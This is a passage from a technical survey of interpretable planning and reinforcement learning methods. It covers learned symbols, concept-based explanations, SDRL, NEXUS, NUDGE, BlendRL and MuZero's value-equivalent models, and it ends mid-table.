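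Learning the sets from data introduced errors. Moving the hand to an object leaves the hand within 0.05 units of it in each direction, exactly the range in which the agent can interact with the object. But the learned start set for pressing the green button put one of the limits at about 0.046. A hand that stops 0.048 units away on that side can press the button but is outside the learned set, so the check Z₁ ⊆ I₂ fails and the planner rejects a plan that always works.

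Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. A classifier gives the probability that an option can start in a given state, and a distribution describes where it is likely to end. The planner multiplies the probabilities along the plan. If the first option can start with probability 0.9 and the second can then start with probability 0.8, the agent can run both with probability 0.72. The symbols are no longer exact, but a small error in a boundary slightly lowers the plan's estimated probability instead of ruling it out.

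### From game records to an operator

In the Treasure Game, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door, take the treasure and return to the ladder where it started. Nine numbers describe the state: the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, key and treasure, the angles of two handles that work the other doors, and the state of the lock. The designers supplied nine options, including "go left", "jump left" and "interact". The agent ran randomly chosen options 4,000 times, recording the state before and after each run, the reward, and which options could start in each state.

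For "jump left", the method turned these records into planning operators as follows:

1. It found which numbers changed during each jump. These were the agent's horizontal and vertical positions.
2. It grouped the jumps by where they ended and merged groups that began in the same places. This gave two versions of the option. In the first, the agent starts on the floor beside a block and lands on top of it. In the second, it starts on the block and either reaches a ledge or misses and falls to the floor.
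3. For each version, it trained a classifier on the start states and fitted a probability distribution to the end states.
4. It split the end distributions into independent parts. Horizontal position and height received separate symbols, and near-duplicates from different options became one symbol.
5. It went through combinations of symbols and estimated, from 100 sampled states each, how likely the option was to be able to start. It dropped combinations below 5 percent and treated those above 95 percent as certain.

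In a simplified notation, one operator for the second version looks like this:

```
jump-left, from symbol28 and symbol29
  no longer true:  symbol28, symbol29
  now true:        symbol1, and one of
      symbol20   probability 0.53   reward -36.32
      symbol17   probability 0.47   reward -62.39
```

Samples from symbol28 and symbol29 together show the agent standing on the block. Symbol1 is its new horizontal position, symbol20 is the height of the ledge, and symbol17 is the height of the floor. A miss carries a larger penalty because the agent has to fall past the ledge before it can finish moving left.

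For the whole game, the method produced 30 symbols and 345 operators. The shortest winning plan takes 42 options, or roughly 3,800 single moves, and an off-the-shelf planner solved the game in 181 milliseconds. Many of the operators describe situations that cannot occur. For example, the classifier for climbing down the top ladder relied almost entirely on height, so the method also generated operators for starting the climb inside solid concrete. These impossible operators did not harm planning, but anyone reading the full list would have to recognise and ignore them.

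### A robot moves a bottle

The largest test used Anathema Device, a mobile robot with two arms, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a switch. The switch controlled a light inside the cupboard that was bright enough to stop the robot from detecting anything in there. An open cupboard door blocked the switch, and the robot couldn't open or close either container while holding a bottle. The researchers programmed the robot's ten skills without writing in these constraints.

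The 167 skill runs were chosen by hand to cover the task evenly. Once the depth images were compressed, each state was described by 30 numbers, including the robot's position and arm joints. The method produced 12 operators, and the planner solved two test tasks in 5 and 4 milliseconds.

In the first task, the robot had to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. It opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the cupboard door, and then went back for the bottle. It followed this order because the operators require free hands to open the cupboard and the light to be off to place the bottle inside. The robot had to switch off the light before opening the cupboard because the open door blocks the switch.

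Konidaris and colleagues call this a very limited demonstration in a room engineered for simplicity. The skills used printed markers to locate handles and surfaces. The method assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, so the researchers added a simple memory that filled in hidden parts of the scene from earlier images.

### Symbols without names

The planning file for the first robot task describes the starting situation as symbol0, symbol3, symbol4, symbol7, symbol9 and symbol12. Konidaris and colleagues added comments next to these symbols, such as "Cooler closed", for human readers, but the planner works without them. To see what a symbol stood for, they sampled 200 states from its distribution, converted them back into images of the room or the robot, and averaged the images.

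A symbol's meaning can be uncertain even when its picture is clear. The picture of symbol3 shows the arms stowed, and the comment calls it "Arm stowed". The operators use it as the condition that the robot is holding nothing, because the arms return to that position after every skill unless they are carrying an object. A person has to know this to see why opening a cupboard requires symbol3. If someone later added a skill that stowed the arms with a cup in one hand, symbol3 would no longer mean that the hands are free, but its picture would stay the same.

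The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", though a person would probably have named that fact first. The bottle can only be in the cupboard, in the cooler or in the robot's hand, so the operator for taking it from the cupboard requires that it is not in the cooler and not in the hand. The symbols also depend on the available skills. For example, a robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while a robot that follows walls to the next corner needs "lower left corner" for the same room.

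Once someone has labelled the symbols, mistakes are much easier to spot than they would be in a network's weights. For example, the operator for driving to the cupboard includes a 4 percent chance that the light switch will flip. Driving across a room shouldn't flip a switch, and Konidaris and colleagues traced the error to image compression in a single recorded run.

Later methods that invent symbols still need this kind of inspection. *From Real World to Logic and Back* (2024) presents a system that learns predicates and high-level actions from a few demonstrations. Its developers had to examine one invented action carefully before they could describe it as placing a plank parallel to another.

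### Symbols for objects

The original method's symbols apply to only one environment. A robot that had learned to pick up a bottle in one office would have to relearn the skill's preconditions and effects for every object in every location. Konidaris and colleagues used fixed symbols without variables and left the more general form to later work.

James, Rosman and Konidaris later developed versions whose symbols carry over between tasks. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) describes one that stores separate features for the agent and for each object, so each symbol refers to the state of one object. It groups objects into types by how the agent's options affect them. If "toggle door" changes two objects the same way and leaves a third unchanged, the first two can share a type. An operator learned on one door then applies to others.

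The tests used a Minecraft-style game world where the agent already had skills such as walking to an item and toggling a door, and where images represented the objects. Across five generated tasks with different layouts, the agent could reuse what it had learned about objects, but each task needed its own labels for locations. The method groups objects into types by effect but does not name the types, so someone still has to look at a type to see that it contains doors. *VisualPredicator* (2024) also starts with ready-made motor skills and a description of the scene as objects, and learns the predicates, preconditions and effects needed to plan with those skills.

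### Starting from the user's words

Some methods avoid the naming problem by giving the agent human symbols before training. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes a method for agents that already exist. The method starts with a list of predicates that the user understands, each with a program that tests whether it is true, and then looks for the agent's skills. It needs a simulator in which the agent can try to get from one state to another.

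The running example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. The agent acts through single keystrokes, while the user's vocabulary includes predicates such as "alive", "next to" and "has key".

The algorithm first records the agent as it solves random tasks. It translates every state into the user's predicates and removes consecutive states with the same description. Each remaining change, such as from "Ganon is alive" to "Ganon is not alive", becomes a candidate capability. The algorithm then replaces specific objects with variables and merges candidates that match.

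A few recordings aren't enough to determine which facts a capability requires. If Link carried the key in every recorded fight, the key might be necessary or irrelevant. Each predicate may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter, and the algorithm constructs a test for which two of these possibilities give different predictions. In this example, it could start a fight without the key. If the agent still defeats Ganon, the key is not required.

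In the final description of this capability, a player next to a living monster can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its cell is empty. The user learns what the agent can achieve, but not the keystrokes. Verma and colleagues tested the method on four games, with agents that either followed hand-coded policies or used a standard search algorithm. The number of tests grew with the size of the grid. None of the agents had learned its policy, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on a trained network.

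They also recruited 108 people online for a user study. One group read descriptions of six capabilities, and the other read descriptions of the keystrokes. Everyone then saw five pairs of game images and chose a sequence that would lead from the first image to the second. After screening, 43 people remained in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group. The capability group gave more correct answers and answered all five questions faster, by a statistically significant margin each time.

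The capability group also matched each description to one of eight short labels. Everyone picked the intended label for four of the six capabilities. For "Go next to Door", 91 percent did. For "Pick Key", 84 percent did, and the rest chose "Break Key".

These results show that people can understand the descriptions, but the comparison favored them. In at least one question, the keystroke group had to compare sequences of a dozen or more keys, which would take longer even if they understood each key perfectly. Choosing a label from a list is also easier than working out a name from sample states, as Konidaris and colleagues had to do.

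### Explaining why another plan is worse

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) use the user's vocabulary to answer the narrower question of why the agent chose its plan instead of the one the user had in mind. Their example is a modified version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key. A user might ask why it doesn't just walk left. The agent's model predicts that walking left fails, but the model may be a simulator or a neural network that has no separate representation of "skull".

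The user supplies concepts such as "skull on the left", with examples of states where each one does and doesn't apply, and the method trains a classifier for each. To explain a failed action, the method lists every concept absent from the state where the action failed, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left". It then samples nearby states in which the same action succeeds. If a concept is absent from one of these states, the action cannot require it, so the method crosses it off the list. An explanation might be that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left.

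If the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the method searches for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for an action. In one example, attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The method also calculates a confidence for each explanation. Suppose that the classifiers are perfect, and that a concept has an initial probability of 1/2 of being a precondition and is true in half of all states. If the action succeeds in five sampled states and the concept is true in all of them, the odds that it is a precondition rise to 32 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. If the concept is instead true in 99 percent of states, even 100 such observations raise the probability only to about 0.73. One correct explanation in *Montezuma's Revenge* ended with a confidence of only 0.511 because it used a very common concept.

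Sreedharan and colleagues tested four failing plans in *Montezuma's Revenge* and several cases in two variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They chose the *Montezuma's Revenge* concepts themselves. For Sokoban, they asked graduate students to play and describe what mattered, then used 18 concepts for one variant and 32 for the other. The classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on average, and the search found the correct explanation in every case.

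In the first user study, 19 of 20 participants preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For plans that cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation that used concepts to a list of each step's cost. Participants were less sure that the explanations were complete, and gave the ones they chose average completeness scores of 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

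A second study measured whether the explanations helped people play. Participants tried a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When they made an invalid move, one group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions an agent would supposedly focus on.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
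|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.78 seconds | 35.87 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds | 52.64 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency maps always highlighted the switch, but they didn't show that the player had to turn it on. Stating the missing precondition nearly gives the player the solution, so the study shows that concepts can be a good way to communicate a rule. It doesn't test whether people understood the agent that supplied the rule.

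Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions according to its model. Their explanations describe what that model predicts and don't examine how a network arrived at its choice. If an agent jumped over the skull only because it had learned to jump at that point on the screen, "moving left requires no skull on the left" would still be true of the game but would not be the agent's reason for jumping.

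### When the vocabulary lacks a word

If Sreedharan and colleagues' search eliminates every concept on the user's list, it reports that a concept is missing, but not which one. It gives no such warning if an irrelevant concept survives. Suppose that pushing the box requires a switch to be on, and that the user has a word for a lamp that lights up with the switch but no word for the switch itself. The lamp is lit in every sampled state where pushing works, so the method reports "lamp lit" as the precondition. More sampling helps only if it reaches a state where the switch is on and the lamp is dark.

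Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a sufficient list of concepts always exists when the number of states and actions is finite. But the proof uses a separate concept for every state, and such a list would be no easier to read than the original model. Their method therefore depends on users having concepts that are precise enough for the task and broad enough to be meaningful.

Verma and colleagues' vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has no word for the direction Link is facing, even though he must face Ganon to strike him. The omission is harmless because Link can turn around. Their guarantees assume that the agent can move between any two states that have the same description, and that the user's predicates can express the capabilities correctly.

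Suppose instead that Link's sword could break permanently and the vocabulary had no word for this. The user's vocabulary would describe states with and without a working sword identically, but Link could defeat Ganon in only some of them. The guarantees would no longer apply, and the published algorithm has no step that warns the user about the missing word. Konidaris and colleagues' method could create a symbol for the sword if the recorded states included its condition and one of the agent's skills changed it. The method might name that symbol symbol31, and a person would have to look through sample states to discover that it meant "the sword is intact".

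## Attaching skills to symbols people supply: Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest

A designer can also choose the symbols first and then train one skill to match each of them. Every skill then starts with a human name, so nobody has to work out later that symbol31 means "the sword is intact". Each skill also has its own objective, which makes it less likely that one skill will end up doing the whole task. But the name describes only what the designer wanted, and the trained network may do something slightly different.

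*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tried this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that Sreedharan and colleagues also used. In SDRL, short for Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning, a planner chains together subtasks that a person has described in symbols, and a controller trains neural networks to carry them out. A meta-controller scores each subtask by how well the networks perform it, and the planner uses the scores to look for a better plan.

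### Thirteen subtasks and a key

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to climb down to a key worth 100 points, then go back and open a door worth 300. The best route takes more than 200 single moves, and the player earns nothing before reaching the key. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, often scores 0.

Lyu and colleagues described the room using six locations: the middle platform, the right door, the lower left ladder, the lower right ladder, the key, and a spot to the left of a rotating skull. This gave 13 subtasks, each defined by the symbolic states before and after it. They also wrote image-recognition code that checks whether a screen matches a symbolic state. An option can start on any screen that matches its "before" state. Its termination function β is 1 on screens that match the "after" state and 0 on others. A person can therefore read where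 each option starts and ends, but not the sub-policy in between.

During training, a network receives a reward of 1 for completing its subtask and −1 if the character loses a life. The meta-controller tracks how often each subtask succeeded over the last 100 episodes. If the success rate is below 0.9, the subtask scores −100. In general, a reliable subtask scores whatever points the game gives for it, but for this game Lyu and colleagues specify −10, to encourage shorter plans. From these scores the meta-controller estimates ρ, the long-run gain from choosing a subtask in a given state, and a plan's quality is the sum of these gains:

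quality(plan) = ρ(s₁, a₁) + ρ(s₂, a₂) + …

The planner's only goal is to find a plan of higher quality than the last one. It assumes a very high gain for any subtask it hasn't tried, so early plans tend to include untried subtasks. The search stops when no better plan exists.

Lyu and colleagues tested this open-ended goal in a small taxi game, where the reward for delivering a passenger fell by 5 with each new task while the reward for collecting a coupon stayed at 10. From the eighth task on, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to this policy, while an earlier system whose planner had the fixed goal of delivering the passenger continued to do so.

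In *Montezuma's Revenge*, SDRL settled on this plan:

1. Go from the middle platform to the lower right ladder.
2. Go to the lower left ladder.
3. Go to the key and collect it (100 points).
4. Return to the lower left ladder.
5. Return to the lower right ladder.
6. Return to the middle platform.
7. Go to the right door and open it (300 points).

Over ten runs, SDRL found the key after about 0.5 million samples of play and converged on the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. The baseline, hierarchical DQN, still couldn't reach 400 reliably after about 2.5 million. Hierarchical DQN attaches its subtasks to objects, whereas SDRL uses pairs of symbolic states, and Lyu and colleagues say SDRL's subtasks are easier to learn. SDRL's advantage therefore reflects a better human breakdown of the room as well as planning.

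The character's route in this plan is easy to follow, but the reason for it is less obvious. The 13 subtasks included direct trips from the lower right ladder to the key, from the key back to that ladder, and from the ladder to the door. Each would have replaced two steps of the plan with one, but the networks never learned these trips reliably, so the planner dropped them and used detours instead. The symbolic layer records this failure only as a low score. It doesn't show why the success rate for another subtask, moving from the ladder to the left of the skull, reached 0.9 and then fell back to 0. Lyu and colleagues attribute that to the instability of DQN training.

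The SDRL paper measures how much data SDRL needs but not how well people understand it. The paper calls interpretability qualitative and illustrates it with plots of when the agent learned each subtask.

A planning description can also supply the options directly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, Lee, Katz and colleagues point out that SDRL needs extra human knowledge to link planning actions to conditions on states. Their method, PaRL, derives this link from the planning operators. An option can start wherever its operator's preconditions hold, and it ends where the operator's effects hold along with any preconditions that the operator leaves unchanged. PaRL also penalises an option for disturbing facts that the operator doesn't mention. Without the penalty, a "go to the door" skill could drop the key on the way and still reach its end state, ruining a plan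 to unlock the door. Lee and colleagues report that PaRL reduced the experience needed in two sets of grid worlds. Someone still has to write the planning model and a function that translates each game state into the model's terms.

### Rewards drafted by a language model

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave part of the designer's work to a language model. Their system, NEXUS (Neural Execution Under Symbols), played several games, including Seaquest, the submarine game in which Bacon and colleagues had found an "up" and a "down" option.

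NEXUS doesn't work from the screen. The game software supplies a list of objects with their positions and other properties. Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the game's manual and a description of these variables, and asked for three or four essential skills with a reward function for each. They then asked for a function that chooses among the skills. After they had corrected the answers, the Seaquest agent had three skills:

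| Skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fight enemies | +1 when the score rises, −1 when the submarine loses a life |
| Rescue divers | Based on the game's count of collected divers |
| Surface | +0.1 when the oxygen refills |

Each skill has its own network, which estimates the value of every action under that skill's reward. In simplified form, the training target for skill n after one step is

rₙ + γ · max Qₙ(s′, a′)

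where rₙ is the skill's reward and the second term is the discounted value of the best next action according to the same network. All the networks learn from every step, whichever skill was running. If the submarine shoots a shark on its way to a diver, the "fight enemies" network sees a reward of 1, the other two see 0, and all three update.

The agent chooses a skill at every step, so NEXUS has no separate termination function. A skill stops when the agent chooses a different one.

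The NEXUS agents learned the intended skills more evenly than ordinary neural agents in Seaquest and in Kangaroo, a platform game in which a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her baby. The ordinary agents mostly learned whichever skill earned the most points. In Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft, the NEXUS agents learned all five skills that GPT-4o had proposed.

The reward functions show what each network was trained to do, but the labels are less precise. The network called "fight enemies" is rewarded for any rise in the score. The game must also give points for things other than fighting, because one NEXUS agent scored more than 9,000 points in a version of Seaquest with no enemies. A reader who relied on the name alone would miss this, much as the label "Arm stowed" left out the fact that the robot's hands were free.

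### One game state, three ways to choose

In the symbolic version of NEXUS, a fixed list of rules chooses the skill. The Seaquest list is short enough to give in full:

```
1. if oxygen is low or all divers are collected:   surface
2. otherwise, if an enemy is close:                fight enemies
3. otherwise, if a diver is available:             rescue divers
4. otherwise:                                      fight enemies
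```

"Low" means below 10, and "close" means within 40 pixels. Suppose the oxygen is at 35, the submarine has three of the six divers on board, a shark is 30 pixels away and another diver is in view. Both conditions in rule 1 are false. The shark is within 40 pixels, so rule 2 applies and the agent fights. If the shark were 50 pixels away, rule 3 would apply and the agent would go for the diver. If the oxygen were at 9, the agent would surface regardless of the sharks and divers.

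The mixed version, which Emunds and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, uses rules only to decide which skills are allowed. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. A network then picks the allowed skill with the highest estimated game reward. With the shark at 30 pixels, the network could pick either fighting or rescuing.

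Emunds and colleagues show the mixed agent in two states like this. It fought in one and went for a more accessible diver in the other. They suggest that it fought because the diver was probably near the enemy, but this is a guess from the picture, since the rules don't include that reason. The mixed agent is also allowed to keep fighting when oxygen is at 9, whereas the symbolic agent is guaranteed to select the surfacing skill.

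In the neural version, a network chooses among all three skills without any rules, so an observer can see the name of the active skill but not why the network chose it.

The mixed agent's network made a large share of its decisions. The agent spent about 20 percent of its Seaquest steps rescuing divers, which was about 30 percent of the steps in which rescuing was allowed. Rescuing was therefore allowed in roughly two thirds of all steps, and because fighting was always allowed, the rules left the choice open in at least that many. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choice with a random one among the allowed skills, performance fell notably in Seaquest and Kangaroo.

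### Sixteen rules or four

To measure how readable these rules are, Emunds and colleagues compared them with NUDGE, an earlier system that applies logic to single actions (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*). NUDGE starts with simple rules for each action and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the rules that agree best with a neural network already trained on the game, then adjusts a weight for each rule to increase the return. In one test game, a learned rule makes the agent jump when an enemy is close.

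Rules about single actions are easy to edit. Delfosse and colleagues trained an agent to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones, then changed the game so that colour mattered instead of size. They replaced the agent's "is bigger" predicate with "same colour" without retraining it. The edited agent averaged 3.26 points. A neural agent, which they could not edit this way, averaged −0.37.

On Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues counted the rules in each policy, the predicates in those rules, and the average number of conditions a reader checks to reach a decision:

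| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The symbolic NEXUS figure is the average number of checks across the four paths through its list. Identifying low oxygen takes one check, a nearby enemy takes three, and the last two outcomes take four each, so the average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues assume that a reader goes through the 16 rules in order, checking every condition in each one, until a rule applies. The checks for the 16 possible stopping points add up to 377, so the average is 377/16 = 23.56.

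This calculation favors NEXUS, because NUDGE's rules join their conditions with "and", so a reader can abandon a rule at the first false condition. If the first condition checked in every failed rule were false, NUDGE's average would drop to about 10.4. But NUDGE evaluates all its rules together rather than in order, using weights and degrees of truth, and turns the results into probabilities for the actions. A reader would need all 46 predicates and the weights to reproduce a decision exactly. Both averages also treat every outcome as equally common, which is unlikely in a real game.

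A larger problem is that only NUDGE's rules lead all the way to an action. Two of them send the submarine up when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, the same conditions that trigger surfacing in NEXUS. Ten others cover aiming, firing and dodging. For example, the submarine fires left if it is facing left and an enemy is visible to its left at the same depth. The remaining four steer toward a diver. NEXUS replaces these last 14 rules with the names "fight enemies" and "rescue divers". Networks with three layers of 64 units now handle the aiming and steering, and the rule count leaves them out. They have no comparable count, because a network weight is not a condition that a reader can check.

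Emunds and colleagues state that their measures cover only the symbolic layer, and note that three or four predicates fit within human working memory. But the mixed version scores as simpler than the symbolic one on these measures, even though its final choice often depends on a network. A designer could lower the count further by moving more of the decision into the network, so the count is useful only for comparing systems whose rules cover the same part of the behaviour.

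### Scores and the manual's goals

Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with PPO and PQN, two neural methods without separate skills, and with other systems that use symbols. They recorded the game score and also counted the divers each agent collected, since the game's manual describes rescuing divers as the aim. They also tested the trained agents in a version of Seaquest with no enemies.

| Agent | Score | Divers | Score without enemies | Divers without enemies |
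|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

All three versions of NEXUS beat the ordinary neural agents on the normal game. Removing the enemies makes Seaquest easier for a person, but PPO, PQN and the neural version of NEXUS all scored 0. The symbolic agent did far better than before, which its rules may explain. With no enemies, rule 2 never applies, so the agent goes after a diver whenever one is available. The mixed agent improved much less, perhaps because it is always allowed to fight and its network learned the value of fighting when enemies were present.

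BlendRL, the only agent to collect more divers than symbolic NEXUS, uses networks in a different place. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine a set of logic rules with a neural policy that works from the screen, and both propose probabilities for single actions. The final probability is

β · neural + (1 − β) · logic

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes with the situation, unlike the termination function that shares its symbol. In Kangaroo, readable rules raise the weight of the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close and give control to the logic when nothing is nearby. If β is 0.8 and the neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.7 while the logic gives it 0.1, the agent punches with probability 0.58. A reader can see when the neural policy is in control, but Emunds and colleagues object that it only maximizes game reward, so the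 reader doesn't know the purpose of its actions, whereas each network in NEXUS has a stated purpose. BlendRL's results also varied widely, and the standard deviation of its score without enemies was larger than the score itself.

Emunds and colleagues removed the threats from Kangaroo and measured progress by the platforms the agent reached, expressed as a percentage of the level.

| Agent | Score | Level completed | Level completed without threats |
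|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| PQN | 950 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural | 1,889 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 1,030 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 909 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 1,522 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 1,956 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

Percentages above 100 presumably include progress after the first level. The symbolic version's advantage in simplified Seaquest doesn't carry over to this game, where removing the threats cut its progress from 83.8 to 52.0 percent. NUDGE, which is readable down to the single action, beat both rule-based versions of NEXUS on every measure in the table. Shindo and colleagues found the same contrast between the games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, NUDGE scored 112.1 in Kangaroo and −3.6 in Seaquest, so logic over single actions can evidently work well in one game and hardly at all in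 another.

Emunds and colleagues attribute the success of NUDGE and BlendRL on the simplified games to extensive hand-coded logic, such as precise conditions for firing. This seems fair for NUDGE's Seaquest rules but applies less clearly to BlendRL, because Shindo and colleagues had a language model generate the rules, the predicates and the code that evaluates them, guided by example rules from NUDGE.

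The count of divers favours NEXUS in another way, because its skills come from the manual and one of them is rewarded specifically for collecting divers, while PPO and PQN learn only from the score. To test whether this extra information was enough to match NEXUS, Emunds and colleagues gave PQN the skill rewards, combined in three ways. All three agents fell well short of NEXUS and tended to concentrate on a single skill. NEXUS's separate networks and its method for choosing among them therefore seem to have helped beyond the information in the manual.

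### What the readable layer left to people and networks

The experiments assume that something has already identified the objects, and none of them used a real detector working from the screen. To imitate an imperfect detector, Emunds and colleagues made 10 percent of detections fail and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. When the errors appeared only after training, every agent in Seaquest performed significantly worse, though the symbolic and mixed versions still rescued relatively many divers. Training with the errors kept the losses small. In Kangaroo the errors sometimes improved performance, possibly because they made the agents explore more.

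The language model's code also needed substantial correction. GPT-4o proposed four Seaquest skills. Emunds and colleagues removed one, "avoid obstacles", and gave the fighting skill a penalty for dying. They also changed the reward functions of all three remaining skills, set the thresholds and reordered the rules. GPT-4o's draft gave a nearby threat priority over low oxygen, but the final version puts surfacing first.

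Part of the draft estimated the number of rescued divers as six minus the number of valid diver positions. If those positions cover only divers on the screen, an empty screen would count as six rescues and could send the submarine to the surface with no divers on board. The final version reads the game's counter instead. Readable code makes it possible to find an error like this, but someone who knows the game has to check for it.

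For Crafter, Emunds and colleagues wrote all the skill rewards themselves and moved combat ahead of eating, drinking and sleeping in priority. They also derived the mixed version's rules by hand in every game. The language model supplied a useful first draft, and they kept much of its structure, but the readable layer is partly their own work.

NEXUS handles only discrete actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. A robot arm that can apply any amount of force would need a different learning method, which Emunds and colleagues consider feasible but did not test. They also leave testing how well people understand NEXUS to future work, so nobody has shown that people predict a NEXUS agent's behaviour better than a NUDGE agent's. If the agent chooses "rescue divers" and then steers its submarine into a shark, the rules explain why it chose that skill but not why it took that path.

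Emunds and colleagues claim that NEXUS greatly reduces symbolic complexity without sacrificing performance. The comparison with PPO and PQN supports this in part, although those agents also received object data instead of images, which may have affected their scores. Comparing the three versions of NEXUS gives the most direct evidence, since they differ mainly in how they choose among skills. In Seaquest, the four-rule list scored 2,229 and the neural version 2,101, so making the choice readable did not visibly hurt performance. In Kangaroo, the rules lowered the score from 1,889 to 1,030 but raised progress through the level from 70.6 to 83.8 percent. The neural version's score varied so much over its six runs that the drop in score may be due to chance. Every version used neural networks to carry out the skills, so the experiments don't show how making the skills readable too would affect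 performance.

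## MuZero: a model trained to predict value, not the world

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a dynamics model and plans by looking ahead in it. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games. Its model is good enough to plan with, but training never required the model's states to correspond to board positions.

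### Three functions and a loss

MuZero trains three functions together, all of them neural networks:

```
encode:    s0 = h(recent observations)
step:      r1, s1 = g(s0, a1)
predict:   p1, v1 = f(s1)
```

The encoder h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a latent state s0. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action a1, and outputs a predicted reward r1 and the next latent state s1. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

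For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its starting point and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors along the way:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the actual reward from the game at that step. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. The policy target is the set of move probabilities that MuZero's search produced at that step. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

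No term in the loss compares a latent state with a board or a screen. The loss doesn't even require s1 to resemble the latent state that the encoder produces from the next real observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of latent states with s0 at the root. Each simulation follows a branch until it reaches an action that the search hasn't tried from that state. MuZero then calls g and f once each, adds the new latent state to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update the averages along the branch. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the first move that the search tried most often. Within the tree, it follows the action with the highest score, which is approximately

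Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found for the action so far, scaled to between 0 and 1. P, the policy prior, is the probability that f assigns to the action. N is the number of visits to all actions from this state, and n is the number of visits to this action. After 49 visits, an untried action gets a bonus of about 4.4 if its prior is 0.5, but only 0.09 if its prior is 0.01. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions that the policy network already favours.

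A person reading this tree could not assume that its branches are legal lines of play. AlphaZero's simulator ruled out illegal moves throughout the tree, whereas MuZero blocks them only at the root, where it can query the real game. Further down, it relies on f having learned to give illegal moves low probabilities. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so a branch in chess might run for several moves after checkmate, through latent states that don't correspond to any position.

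### Two models with the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of models like this. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v under a policy π is

(Tπ v)(s) = expected value of [reward + γ · v(next state)]

where π picks the action and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

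*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defined a looser version of value equivalence that drops the set of functions. A model qualifies if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

The one-door grid shows how much this leaves undetermined. Cells are written as (row, column), so (1,1) is the top left corner, (2,4) is the door and (2,7) is the goal. One possible policy goes east in the middle row. In the top and bottom rows, it goes east until it meets a wall and then steps into the middle row.

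Model A is the true grid. Model B is identical except that whenever a move would end in the top row, the agent lands in the mirror-image cell of the bottom row. Starting from the top left corner, the two models predict these routes to the door:

| Step | Model A | Model B | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (1,1) | 0.53 |
| 1 | (1,2) | (3,2) | 0.59 |
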